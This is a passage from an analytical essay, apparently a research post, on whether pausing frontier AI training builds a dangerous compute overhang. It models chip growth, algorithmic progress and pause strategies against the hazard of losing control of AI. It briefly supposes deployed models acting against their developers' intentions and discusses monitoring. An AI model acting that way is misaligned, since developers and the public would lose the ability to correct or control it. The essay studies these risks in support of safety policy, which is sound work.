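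Combining the two estimates gives a rough chance of a great future if Plan A is attempted. If half of all attempts succeed and have a 95 per cent chance of a great future, and the other half break down and have a chance of x per cent, the overall chance is 47.5 + x/2 per cent. Even if x is zero, this is well above the author's default estimate of 20 per cent, so someone who shares that pessimism should try Plan A even if no breakdown leads to a great future. Someone who thinks the future has a 90 per cent chance of going well without a slowdown should try it only if x is above 85, which means a breakdown must lower the chance by less than five percentage points. A takeoff 25 times faster could easily lower it by more than that.

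## How much would accumulate and how quickly it could be used

The dry tinder calculation assumes that governments deliberately expand the stock of chips until 2040. A pause starting from today's industry would build up much less overhang. The difference depends on how fast chips and algorithms are improving now, and on whether they would keep that pace while frontier training was paused. Hardware growth is fairly well documented, but estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms vary by a factor of about 20.

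### How fast the stock of chips is growing

The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that it surged in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

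Cheaper computing explains only part of the 3.3-fold annual growth. Belrose's estimate that computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years uses data that end in 2021. More recently, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, six times faster than the price of computing. If "six times faster" compares exponential rates, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before. The rest of the growth, a little over twofold a year, comes from buyers spending more.

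By a rough calculation, the world's stock would be about 3.6 times as large after a two-year pause if spending on chips stayed level while prices kept falling. If sales instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about seven times as large. Neither figure subtracts chips that wear out, and both are well below the 16-fold growth in the opening example.

Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is still outside the top labs, in uses such as robotics, biology and recommender systems. But the leading labs are growing faster. In 2025 the global stock of compute roughly tripled, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In an interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute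 by 2028* (Patel 2026), the analyst Dylan Patel expects the two companies to outbid other buyers because they can earn more from each chip. If he is right, the chip industry will depend on them much more in 2028 than it does now, so a pause then could reduce chip orders more than a pause now.

### The 2026 shortage

Whether a pause would reduce orders at all depends on what companies want the chips for. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, says the AI industry spent the years after ChatGPT's release in 2022 using up a large overhang. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI chips. By the second quarter of 2026 that slack was running out. One analyst he cites expected AI to take more than half of all memory-chip production in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips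 had been falling, as is normal for ageing equipment, but then rose sharply.

Much of the pressure comes from customers. A software engineer may now have many AI agents working at once, and can use more tokens (the small units of text that models process) in a day than a casual user does in a year. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their usage limits sooner at busy times, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as its coding assistant reached four million developers a week.

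The 2023 chip shortage was weak evidence about overhang because several explanations fit it. The 2026 shortage is more informative. A company that had to stop training could still sell the use of all its chips, so chip orders would probably hold up through a short pause. During a long pause, customers might lose interest in models that had stopped improving, but nobody has yet observed how customers behave in that situation.

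The shortage also limits how fast hardware can accumulate. A factory can switch from gaming chips to AI chips only once. Newman reports a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip production by 2030, and that computing capacity will then be unable to keep growing at its present rate. Hardware might therefore accumulate more slowly during a pause in the 2030s than during one starting now.

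### What the estimates of algorithmic progress measure

Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a threefold yearly reduction, a figure used in many later models of AI progress. They covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which Ho co-wrote, put scores from many benchmarks on one scale and estimated a sixfold yearly reduction. Other methods in the same paper gave 10-fold and 20-fold. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate was 16-fold.

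A review of this literature by Epoch AI explains why estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much. One common method measures how fast the training compute used by models that reach a chosen score has fallen. Few models have a published compute figure, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be more than 200-million-fold. The alternative is a statistical model of how compute, time and capability are related, which gives steadier estimates but can be badly wrong if its assumptions are wrong. The review, which also criticises its author's own papers, gives a guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

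*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites annual gains of 3-fold to 60-fold. Over a two-year pause, these would compound to between 9-fold and 3,600-fold.

The 13-fold fall in cost comes from Roodman (2026). The full report, *The plunging price of thought*, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost depends on chip prices and on how efficiently models run, as well as on how developers train them, so its fall is a poor guide to how much stronger the first new model after a pause would be. It is a better guide to how many copies of an existing model a company could run for the same money, which matters if those copies do AI research.

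The table compares the main estimates, including one from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), whose model of the link between compute and algorithms is discussed below.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range given | What gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training to a given level of performance |
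| Scher (2025) | 16-fold | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 | Mostly pre-training to a given score |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Mostly pre-training to a given score on a combined scale |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | Training to handle software tasks of a given length |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | | Running a model that reaches a given score |

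Unusually direct evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic released in December 2026. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post about the disclosure, that count covers the later stages of training as well as pre-training. A commenter on the post pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

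A run of 10^26 FLOP is not very big for the hardware now available. Epoch AI calculates that 100,000 H100 chips could complete one in about two months. The data centre Colossus 1 has more chips than that, and xAI is handing it over to Anthropic because xAI can't use the capacity itself. So companies already do smaller training runs than they could, even without any restriction. Anthropic presumably gets more from using the chips for experiments and customers than for a larger training run. If so, a company released from a cap on training wouldn't necessarily start the biggest run its hardware allowed.

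### Better data and methods that need scale

"Algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because much of the gain comes from better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by training small models on combinations of published methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is lower than any estimate in the table, perhaps because the largest models were trained with only 10^19 FLOP.

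Under a cap on training runs, companies could keep building up a stockpile of good data for the first run after the cap ended.

Some methods also help more as training runs get larger. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design, and found the transformer about six times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. The paper extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP and got a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. That total is highly uncertain because its experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP.

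*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with three times as much in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken about 3.3 times as much compute as the 2026 run used. At the 2025 run size, the 2026 methods would have given only a 2.5-fold saving. If a pause capped runs at the 2025 size, the company would get the 2.5-fold gain immediately and the rest when it was allowed to train larger models.

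Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. Runs would grow much more after a long cap, and the delayed gain might also be much larger.

### If algorithms need experiments

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how far algorithms would keep improving if compute grew more slowly. They measure an AI's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the AI completes 50% of the time. The evaluation group METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over that period.

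Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute. The second gives the speed of algorithmic progress, which rises with experiment compute at a rate set by λ, the equivalent of the research elasticity. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easier ones.

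Because ideas get harder to find, a fixed amount of experimental compute produces smaller and smaller percentage gains in efficiency. To keep efficiency growing exponentially, developers must increase their experiments exponentially. Efficiency then eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of E. An earlier estimate puts λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI, so efficiency and E grow at almost the same rate.

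If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its exponential rate would halve, and time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Including researchers in the model changes this little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute slowed, the rate of progress would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

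Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods and varied the compute, so differences between the models should mostly reflect compute. The theory predicts that plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales gives a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation across 30 data points, and 95 per cent after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. Gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and don't consider the result decisive.

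The test supports the first equation, but it holds algorithms constant, so it provides no evidence about the second. A forecast for a pause depends mainly on the second equation. The assumption that experiments drive algorithmic progress is plausible, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but nobody has tested the assumption by taking compute away from a frontier developer.

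Under the model, a pause that lets experiments keep growing leaves algorithmic progress almost untouched. If experiments stay the same size, progress continues but slows. Solving the second equation for that case gives

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate when the pause begins. Starting from a gain of 3.5-fold a year, algorithms would be about 3.4 times as efficient after two years with a research elasticity of one, and 4.9 times with an elasticity of one half. On the old trend they would have been 12 times as efficient. If experiments stopped completely, the model predicts no progress at all, which must be slightly too low, because people can have good ideas without a data centre.

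The next table combines these results with the earlier chip figures. It shows how the inputs would grow during a two-year freeze on frontier training, with each set to 1 at the start.

| What happens during the freeze | Chips | Algorithms | Effective compute within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and experiments keep growing as now | 7 | 12 | About 85 |
| Chip spending and the size of experiments stay level | 3.6 | 3.4 to 4.9 | About 12 to 18 |
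| No new chips, and experiments stay level | 1 | 3.4 to 4.9 | 3.4 to 4.9 |
| No new chips and no experiments | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top row would be about 250, and if they improved tenfold, about 700. The size of the overhang therefore depends heavily on both the estimate and the policy. Holding chip spending and experiments constant would shrink the overhang about as much as replacing the tenfold estimate with the 3.5-fold one.

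Growth in the stock of chips would also reduce the effect of a one-off cut to the compute used for experiments, as it would under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts capability research from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent. With an elasticity of one half, the cut would slow research about 1.8-fold at first, but if the company's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, the effect would be gone within about a year.

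### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems speed up AI research without more compute. In their model, researchers are never the bottleneck, so a sudden supply of AI researchers would change nothing. They say their results hold only as long as compute is the main constraint.

This may be starting to change. In November 2026 an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Under the model, that could happen only if Anthropic's compute had also begun to grow much faster. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI to take on more of the research into algorithms, and thinks progress could accelerate even if training runs don't grow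 much, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

How far this could go is unsettled. Much of the debate depends on how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. AI research could keep accelerating itself if that number is above one, but the acceleration would die out if it is below one. The estimates that Epoch AI reviewed fall on both sides. The researcher who wrote the review considers a software-driven explosion less likely than he once did, because so many past gains needed larger training runs, but he doesn't rule it out.

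If compute is not the main constraint, a freeze on training that lets companies use existing models for research could build up far more overhang than the top row of the table shows. Slower chip growth would then do less to prevent that buildup. The age limit on research models and the rule reserving compute for customers in the AI Futures Project's pacing plan would matter more.

### How quickly developers could use it

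Chips would be the quickest part of an overhang to use, since a company can move them from serving customers to training without building anything. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected that leading companies could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their total stock, even if that stock grew more slowly. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that raised capability research from 20 per cent of its compute back to 66 per cent would immediately have 3.3 times as much compute for that research.

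Taking chips away from customers would lose a company revenue that helps pay for those chips. OpenAI closed Sora, which shows that a company will drop a popular product when it has a better use for the hardware, but dropping most of its paying customers would be a much bigger step. A company might still do it if it expected to gain a lot by restarting first. Outsiders could better judge how much compute could be moved if they knew how the chips were being used now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the figures that should be public.

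Some of the hardware may be less suited to training models than to running them. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Part of the recent improvement is therefore in running models and wouldn't fully carry over to pre-training. It would help more with later stages of training, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results.

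Getting more chips takes much longer. Epoch AI's estimates of the wait rise with the size of the investment:

| What the developer needs | Rough investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
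| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time, though there are exceptions. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size would normally take one to two years. Meta's Hyperion cluster, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

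These waits would delay developers after a pause only if construction had stopped during it. If companies kept building, the data centres would be ready when the restriction ended. If a rule also halted construction, developers would restart with their old stock of chips, and companies would need years to add many more. An existing data centre can change hands much faster, as Colossus 1 did, so one developer might grow quickly by taking over another's.

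After a pause, a company with plenty of chips would still have to train a model, which can take months, and make the methods it had developed work at a larger scale. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many innovations look good in small tests and then disappoint in large ones. A company that had spent two years on small experiments might have dozens of improvements it had never tested at large scale. It would risk wasting a huge run if it tried them all at once, but testing them in a series of larger and larger runs would be slower. The company could shorten this work if the pause had allowed medium-sized runs, or if AI systems did much of the engineering.

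## Whether a faster restart cancels the benefit of delay

A company that came out of a pause with several times its old stock of chips could do research faster. The overhang objection is that this extra speed would do enough harm to cancel the benefit of the pause. In economists' models, whether that is true depends on whether danger builds up with time, with each gain in capability, or with the speed of the gains.

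### How danger adds up

A hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The sum of the hazard over all the months of a period is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe P is about 11 per cent. H and P are close when H is small, but the gap widens as H grows, because a catastrophe can happen only once. For example, halving H from 1.386 to 0.693 lowers P only from 75 to 50 per cent.

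EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with separating two sources of danger. State hazard grows with the time spent at a given level of capability. Asteroid strikes are an example, because the longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit. A deployed AI model that might act against its developers' intentions also creates state hazard, since every month of use gives it another opportunity to do so. Step hazard comes from each gain in capability, as when a company trains a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. In the simplest version, step hazard depends on how much frontier capability increases, not on how long the increase takes.

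Suppose a lab takes three years instead of 18 months to cross the same range of capability. It spends twice as long at each level, so state hazard doubles while step hazard stays the same. Slowing down therefore makes a catastrophe more likely unless somebody uses the extra time to make the models safer.

Bostrom applied the same distinction to computer hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of his book, he thought fast hardware progress was broadly undesirable, largely because he judged the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it. If so, waiting adds relatively little risk, and is worth doing if it makes the step even slightly safer.

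### What a temporary pause has to achieve

A pause can lower the monthly hazard while it lasts and still raise the total. Suppose a period of rapid AI progress has a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 per cent probability of a catastrophe. A company stops for a year near the beginning, and during that year the only hazard comes from existing models, at 0.01 a month. If the company then follows its old path at its old speed, it still faces the whole 1.386, and the pause has added 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe rises to about 78 per cent. To break even, the pause has to reduce the total later hazard by about 9 per cent.

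Removing the danger permanently is worth far more than lowering it temporarily. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a civilisation whose technology creates a hazard of human extinction or an equally bad outcome. The civilisation can survive in the long run only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough that its total over all time is finite. If technology permanently stops advancing at a level that still carries any hazard, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. The same applies to a permanent AI ban if existing models remain dangerous and nobody makes them safer.

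*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Binder assumes that a superintelligent system, once safely deployed, would end the other threats to humanity. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the system's chance of working safely grows by a larger percentage each year than the annual risk from those other threats, the background hazard. If the deployment risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, people should wait until the deployment risk is about 1 per cent. With a background hazard of 1 per cent a year, they should accept a deployment risk of about 9 per cent. A government that fears its own destruction faces a higher background hazard than humanity as a whole, so it would deploy earlier than is best for everyone.

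Some readers have taken the result about permanent stagnation as an argument against any pause. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a newsletter essay for business executives, concludes that pausing "merely increases exposure time" once danger exists. That is correct if nobody learns anything during the pause and the later path stays the same. But a temporary pause adds only limited exposure, which may be tiny if the models in use at the time are not very dangerous.

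Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their result covers only a balanced change in the speed of all technology. It does not show what happens if a government delays some technologies but not others, as it would by pausing frontier training while letting chip production and security research continue.

### A lab whose compute keeps growing

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this accounting to a single frontier lab. The lab starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and finishes with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, it devotes half of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers.

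Research speed depends on the model that helps with the research and on the compute available for it:

v = φ × (research compute)^0.5

Here φ is how productive the lab's current model makes research, and the exponent, one half, is the research elasticity. Compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff. That alone would make research 2.8 times as fast. Better models contribute another factor of ten, so research is 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start, and the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

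Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger of every later model. The monthly hazard is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

The state hazard h depends on the current model's capability, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and v is the speed. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Gan assumes that state and step hazard each contribute half the danger, and that the danger rises so steeply that three quarters of it comes in the last three months.

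Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements about how a takeoff might go, not from measurements: 18 months at full speed, a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI, and a 40 per cent chance under a system in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan represents that system as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute standing still, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the risk to be 40 per cent. The result is m = 0.086 a month, which means that a month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

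A year at that rate reduces the later hazard to about 36 per cent of its value, from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting with the initial model adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which gives a probability of 40 per cent.

The argument is partly circular because Gan assumes that safety research is productive enough to make the AI Futures Project's estimate correct. The model therefore can't show that the estimate is right. It can still show what follows if the estimate is right, in particular whether growing compute cancels the benefit of delay.

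Gan's formula for the value of a pause is useful whatever numbers go into it. A short pause removes m times the hazard still ahead and adds the state hazard of the current model. At the start of the takeoff, a one-month pause removes about 0.119 and adds 0.002. Near the end, little hazard is left to reduce and the current model is dangerous, so a pause does harm from month 15.9 onwards. If the lab moves its research compute to safety during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If all its compute serves customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest option for pacing American companies, it learns half as fast, and pausing helps only until month 14.8.

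These dates come from a version in which the lab resumes its old path at its old speed, as if its stock of chips had not grown, and safety research is equally productive with weak and strong models. Bostrom's case for pausing late assumes that safety research is more productive with strong models. Gan tests this by letting safety research become three times as productive over the takeoff. With that change alone, the best time to start a 12-month pause is still immediately. If half of what researchers learn from the first model also becomes useless by the last one, the best start moves to month 9.2. The later pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, only slightly more than the 45 from an immediate pause.

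### Spending the surplus on safety or on speed

If compute quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late can do its capability research with one eighth of its chips instead of half, because that is the same number of chips. It can then follow the path it would have taken, progressing at the same speed but reaching each level of capability twelve months later. The other seven eighths of its compute is left for safety research and customers.

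A compute overhang doesn't have to produce a jump, because a lab can spend the surplus compute on faster AI development, safety work, or serving customers. The overhang objection assumes that companies and governments will choose speed. Competition gives them a strong reason to, but a rule about how labs may divide their compute could change that choice.

In Gan's scenario, a faster restart raises the chance of a catastrophe by about five percentage points but leaves most of the benefit of a pause in place. If the lab pauses for a year at the start, moves its research compute to safety, and then repeats its old path at its old speed, the chance falls from 75 to 15 per cent. If the pause begins six weeks later and the lab then returns to using half its compute for capability research, so that it goes faster than before, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

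Those five points come mainly from lost learning time. A lab that resumes at its usual share of compute finishes about five months late instead of twelve, so safety researchers have less time with the later AI models. In this version of the model, faster development is not itself an added danger.

The safest policy Gan considers puts all the compute into safety research for a year. The lab then repeats its original path with one eighth of its compute and gives the rest to safety. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 2 per cent, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates this loss at 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The loss is surprisingly small because services are worth much more once the final model exists. Another policy loses only 4.1 per cent of the five-year value but leaves an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophe. It starts with 7.5 months of learning,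 then gives 21 per cent of compute to capability research, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers.

A company with no revenue for two and a half years would have trouble buying the chips that the policy depends on. Gan's model omits this problem because it treats the growth of compute as fixed whatever the lab does. The funding problem makes the cheaper policy more realistic, though that policy still gives up about half the value of services in the first two years.

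This also depends on productive safety research. Gan asks what it would take for a regulator to promise both that the hazard stays below about 0.05 a month and that no milestone arrives more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Even with all the lab's compute, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17 months. The lab has 30 months, counting the normal 18-month takeoff and the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan estimates, the regulator could not keep both promises under any division of compute. Under the policy that gives customers nothing, 69 per cent of the estimated productivity is enough to keep both.

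Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units, so a regulator couldn't know whether it is above or below the threshold.

### A pause that helps without teaching anything

Gan also considers the worst case for safety research, in which it produces no knowledge. Even then, a pause can lower the risk if compute is growing. Without that growth, a pause would be expected to do harm, as in the example where a wasted year raised the risk from 75 to 78 per cent.

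Suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff while its stock of chips quadruples, and then returns to using half of them for capability research. The year of waiting adds 0.0282 to cumulative hazard. When the lab resumes, it has four times the compute it would have had at the same stage without the pause, so its research is twice as fast. It passes more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels of capability, and this shorter exposure subtracts 0.201. The net effect is that cumulative hazard falls by 0.173, and the chance of a catastrophe drops from 75 to about 70 per cent.

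Here the overhang makes the pause worthwhile, because the lab spends its extra time with a fairly safe model and less time with dangerous ones. This result contradicts the overhang objection, and it follows from Gan's assumption of an even split between state and step hazard. The lab accumulates less state hazard when it moves faster, while step hazard doesn't change.

The benefit depends on when the pause begins. The 0.201 reduction in risk after the restart changes little with the starting date, but the risk added during the pause rises as the lab's current model becomes more dangerous. A 12-month pause that begins at month 12.8 adds as much risk as it removes, and one that begins later raises the total risk. At month 12.8, the lab is only about a third of the way from the first model to the last on Gan's scale, because most of the capability gains come near the end.

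Slowdowns that lengthen the dangerous period raise the risk of catastrophe if people learn nothing from safety research. Gan models a rule that reserves compute for customers and safety and leaves 7.7 per cent for capability research. It delays the end of the takeoff by a year and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes researchers use models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because the restriction slows research most when models are improving fastest. Both rules resemble ones the AI Futures Project has proposed, but the project's own example of the second uses a nine-month lag, so the increase from a real rule might be smaller. The value of both rules depends almost entirely on what people learn while they are in force.

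I would be wary of using the result about wasted pauses as an argument for pausing.

### If danger rises faster than speed

Gan's step hazard is proportional to speed. If a lab gains capability twice as fast, its step hazard per month doubles, but it needs half as many months to make the same gain, so the total hazard is unchanged. Gan notes that if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could add risk, and identifies this as the overhang worry.

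Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out the general case. Suppose monthly step hazard is proportional to speed raised to some power β. Covering one unit of capability takes 1/v months, so the hazard for each unit is proportional to

v^β × 1/v = v^(β−1)

If β is one, the speed of progress doesn't affect the hazard of each gain. Faster progress makes each gain safer if β is below one and more dangerous if β is above one. Doubling the speed doubles the hazard of each gain when β is two and quadruples it when β is three.

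Two features of AI development suggest that β is above one. People need time to test a model, understand a failure and fix it, and much of that work doesn't go faster when a lab has more chips. When a company changes several things at once, the changes may also interact in ways nobody has seen. On the other hand, some safety measures protect against many dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from each biological experiment by the same proportion however many are under way. Safety equipment that each laboratory must have separately lacks this advantage. A good tool for monitoring AI systems might be like the wastewater programme, while careful testing of each new model is more like the laboratory equipment.

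They also find that fast progress can be safer than the formula implies if the government responds well to danger, because a higher hazard leads it to impose stricter precautions. Speed may then raise the total risk only if β is somewhat above one. But this assumes that the government balances safety against consumption correctly, and during a rapid restart it might not have time to react.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, revised 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted by 2PM, this holds as long as there is any state risk, but the safest rate may be finite if hazard rises faster than speed. The paper's argument against slowing down therefore still allows that progress can be too fast.

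### How steeply danger would have to rise

Neither paper combines safety learning with a hazard that rises faster than speed, but a rough calculation can. Suppose a lab pauses for δ months and then returns to its usual division of compute. If research speed grows at a rate γ a month while the lab waits, the lab resumes e^(γδ) times as fast as it would have moved at the same capability without a pause. Safety learning at a rate m multiplies the hazard by e^(−mδ). Just after the pause, the step hazard for each unit of capability has therefore changed by a factor of

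e^([(β−1)γ − m]δ)

The pause lowers this hazard if β is below 1 + m/γ. The length of the pause affects how much the hazard changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

In Gan's scenario, γ is 0.058, half the growth rate of compute, and m is 0.086. The break-even value of β is about 2.5. After a 12-month pause, research is twice as fast, while safety learning has reduced the hazard to 36 per cent of its old level. If β is two, the extra speed doubles that to 71 per cent, so each gain in capability is still less dangerous than it would have been without the pause. If β is three, the figure is 142 per cent, so the pause has made each gain more dangerous.

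Growth could be faster than this. If compute grows fivefold a year and each tenfold increase makes research five times as fast, as the AI Futures Project assumes in its work on Plan A, γ is about 0.094 and the break-even value of β falls to about 1.9. After a year's pause, a lab would restart three times as fast, and if β is two, the hazard of each gain would be about 10 per cent higher than without the pause.

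The result also depends on what the lab does with its compute during the pause. The table uses Gan's learning rates for each case.

| During the pause | Safety learning per month (m) | Break-even β with Gan's growth | Break-even β with faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All compute serves customers | 0.043 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 0.086 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
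| Research compute moves to safety | 0.186 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Moving research compute to safety has a larger effect than anything else in the table. The margin is much smaller if companies only serve customers during the pause, although that kind of pause is easier to enforce.

A lab avoids the problem if it uses its larger stock of chips to repeat its old path at its old speed. The hazard of each gain then depends only on safety learning, whatever β is. This is a strong reason to limit the speed of the restart as well as the length of the pause, and it would matter most if β were high.

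These figures describe the moment just after the restart, and both the extra speed and the benefit of the pause shrink as the lab catches up. In Gan's scenario, with β at two and safety research at its usual share, the hazard of each gain is 29 per cent lower at the restart but only 14 per cent lower by the end of the takeoff, where most of the danger is. The calculation also leaves out state hazard. Waiting adds some state hazard, and passing through the later levels faster removes some. For an early pause, the net effect would favour pausing.

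Algorithms are a more serious omission. The calculation counts only the speed-up from extra compute, but researchers might also have built up better methods that they hadn't been allowed to use. If those methods and the new chips together made progress ten times as fast after a one-year pause, the break-even value of β would fall from 2.5 to about 1.4, assuming safety research kept its usual share.

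Assuming a constant learning rate probably overstates how much researchers would learn during a long pause. They tend to solve the easier problems first, and may eventually need a stronger model to make further progress. If chips kept accumulating after learning had slowed, each additional month would add more to the speed of the restart than to safety. A pause could then be helpful if it lasted one year but harmful if it lasted three. β might also rise with speed. Testers might manage a change from one new model every six months to one every three, but one a week could overwhelm them.

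The calculation assumes a single lab that has no rivals and follows the rules it is given. In practice, the lab that restarts might be a different one that lacks the first lab's safety knowledge. A rival with the extra chips and none of that knowledge would get the whole increase in speed, and its break-even value of β would be one. Gan treats the rival only as a deadline and leaves agreements between countries to a companion paper.

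## Whether an agreement can last while capacity grows

While restrictions are still in force, an overhang can make cheating easier each year, even if every country complies. Suppose several countries agree to stop frontier training but keep building data centres and looking for better methods. A government that breaks the agreement in the third year has far more chips than one that breaks it in the first month, so it needs less time to reach a dangerous level of capability, and other governments have less time to notice and respond.

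### The response window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the single-lab model to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower's speed has two parts:

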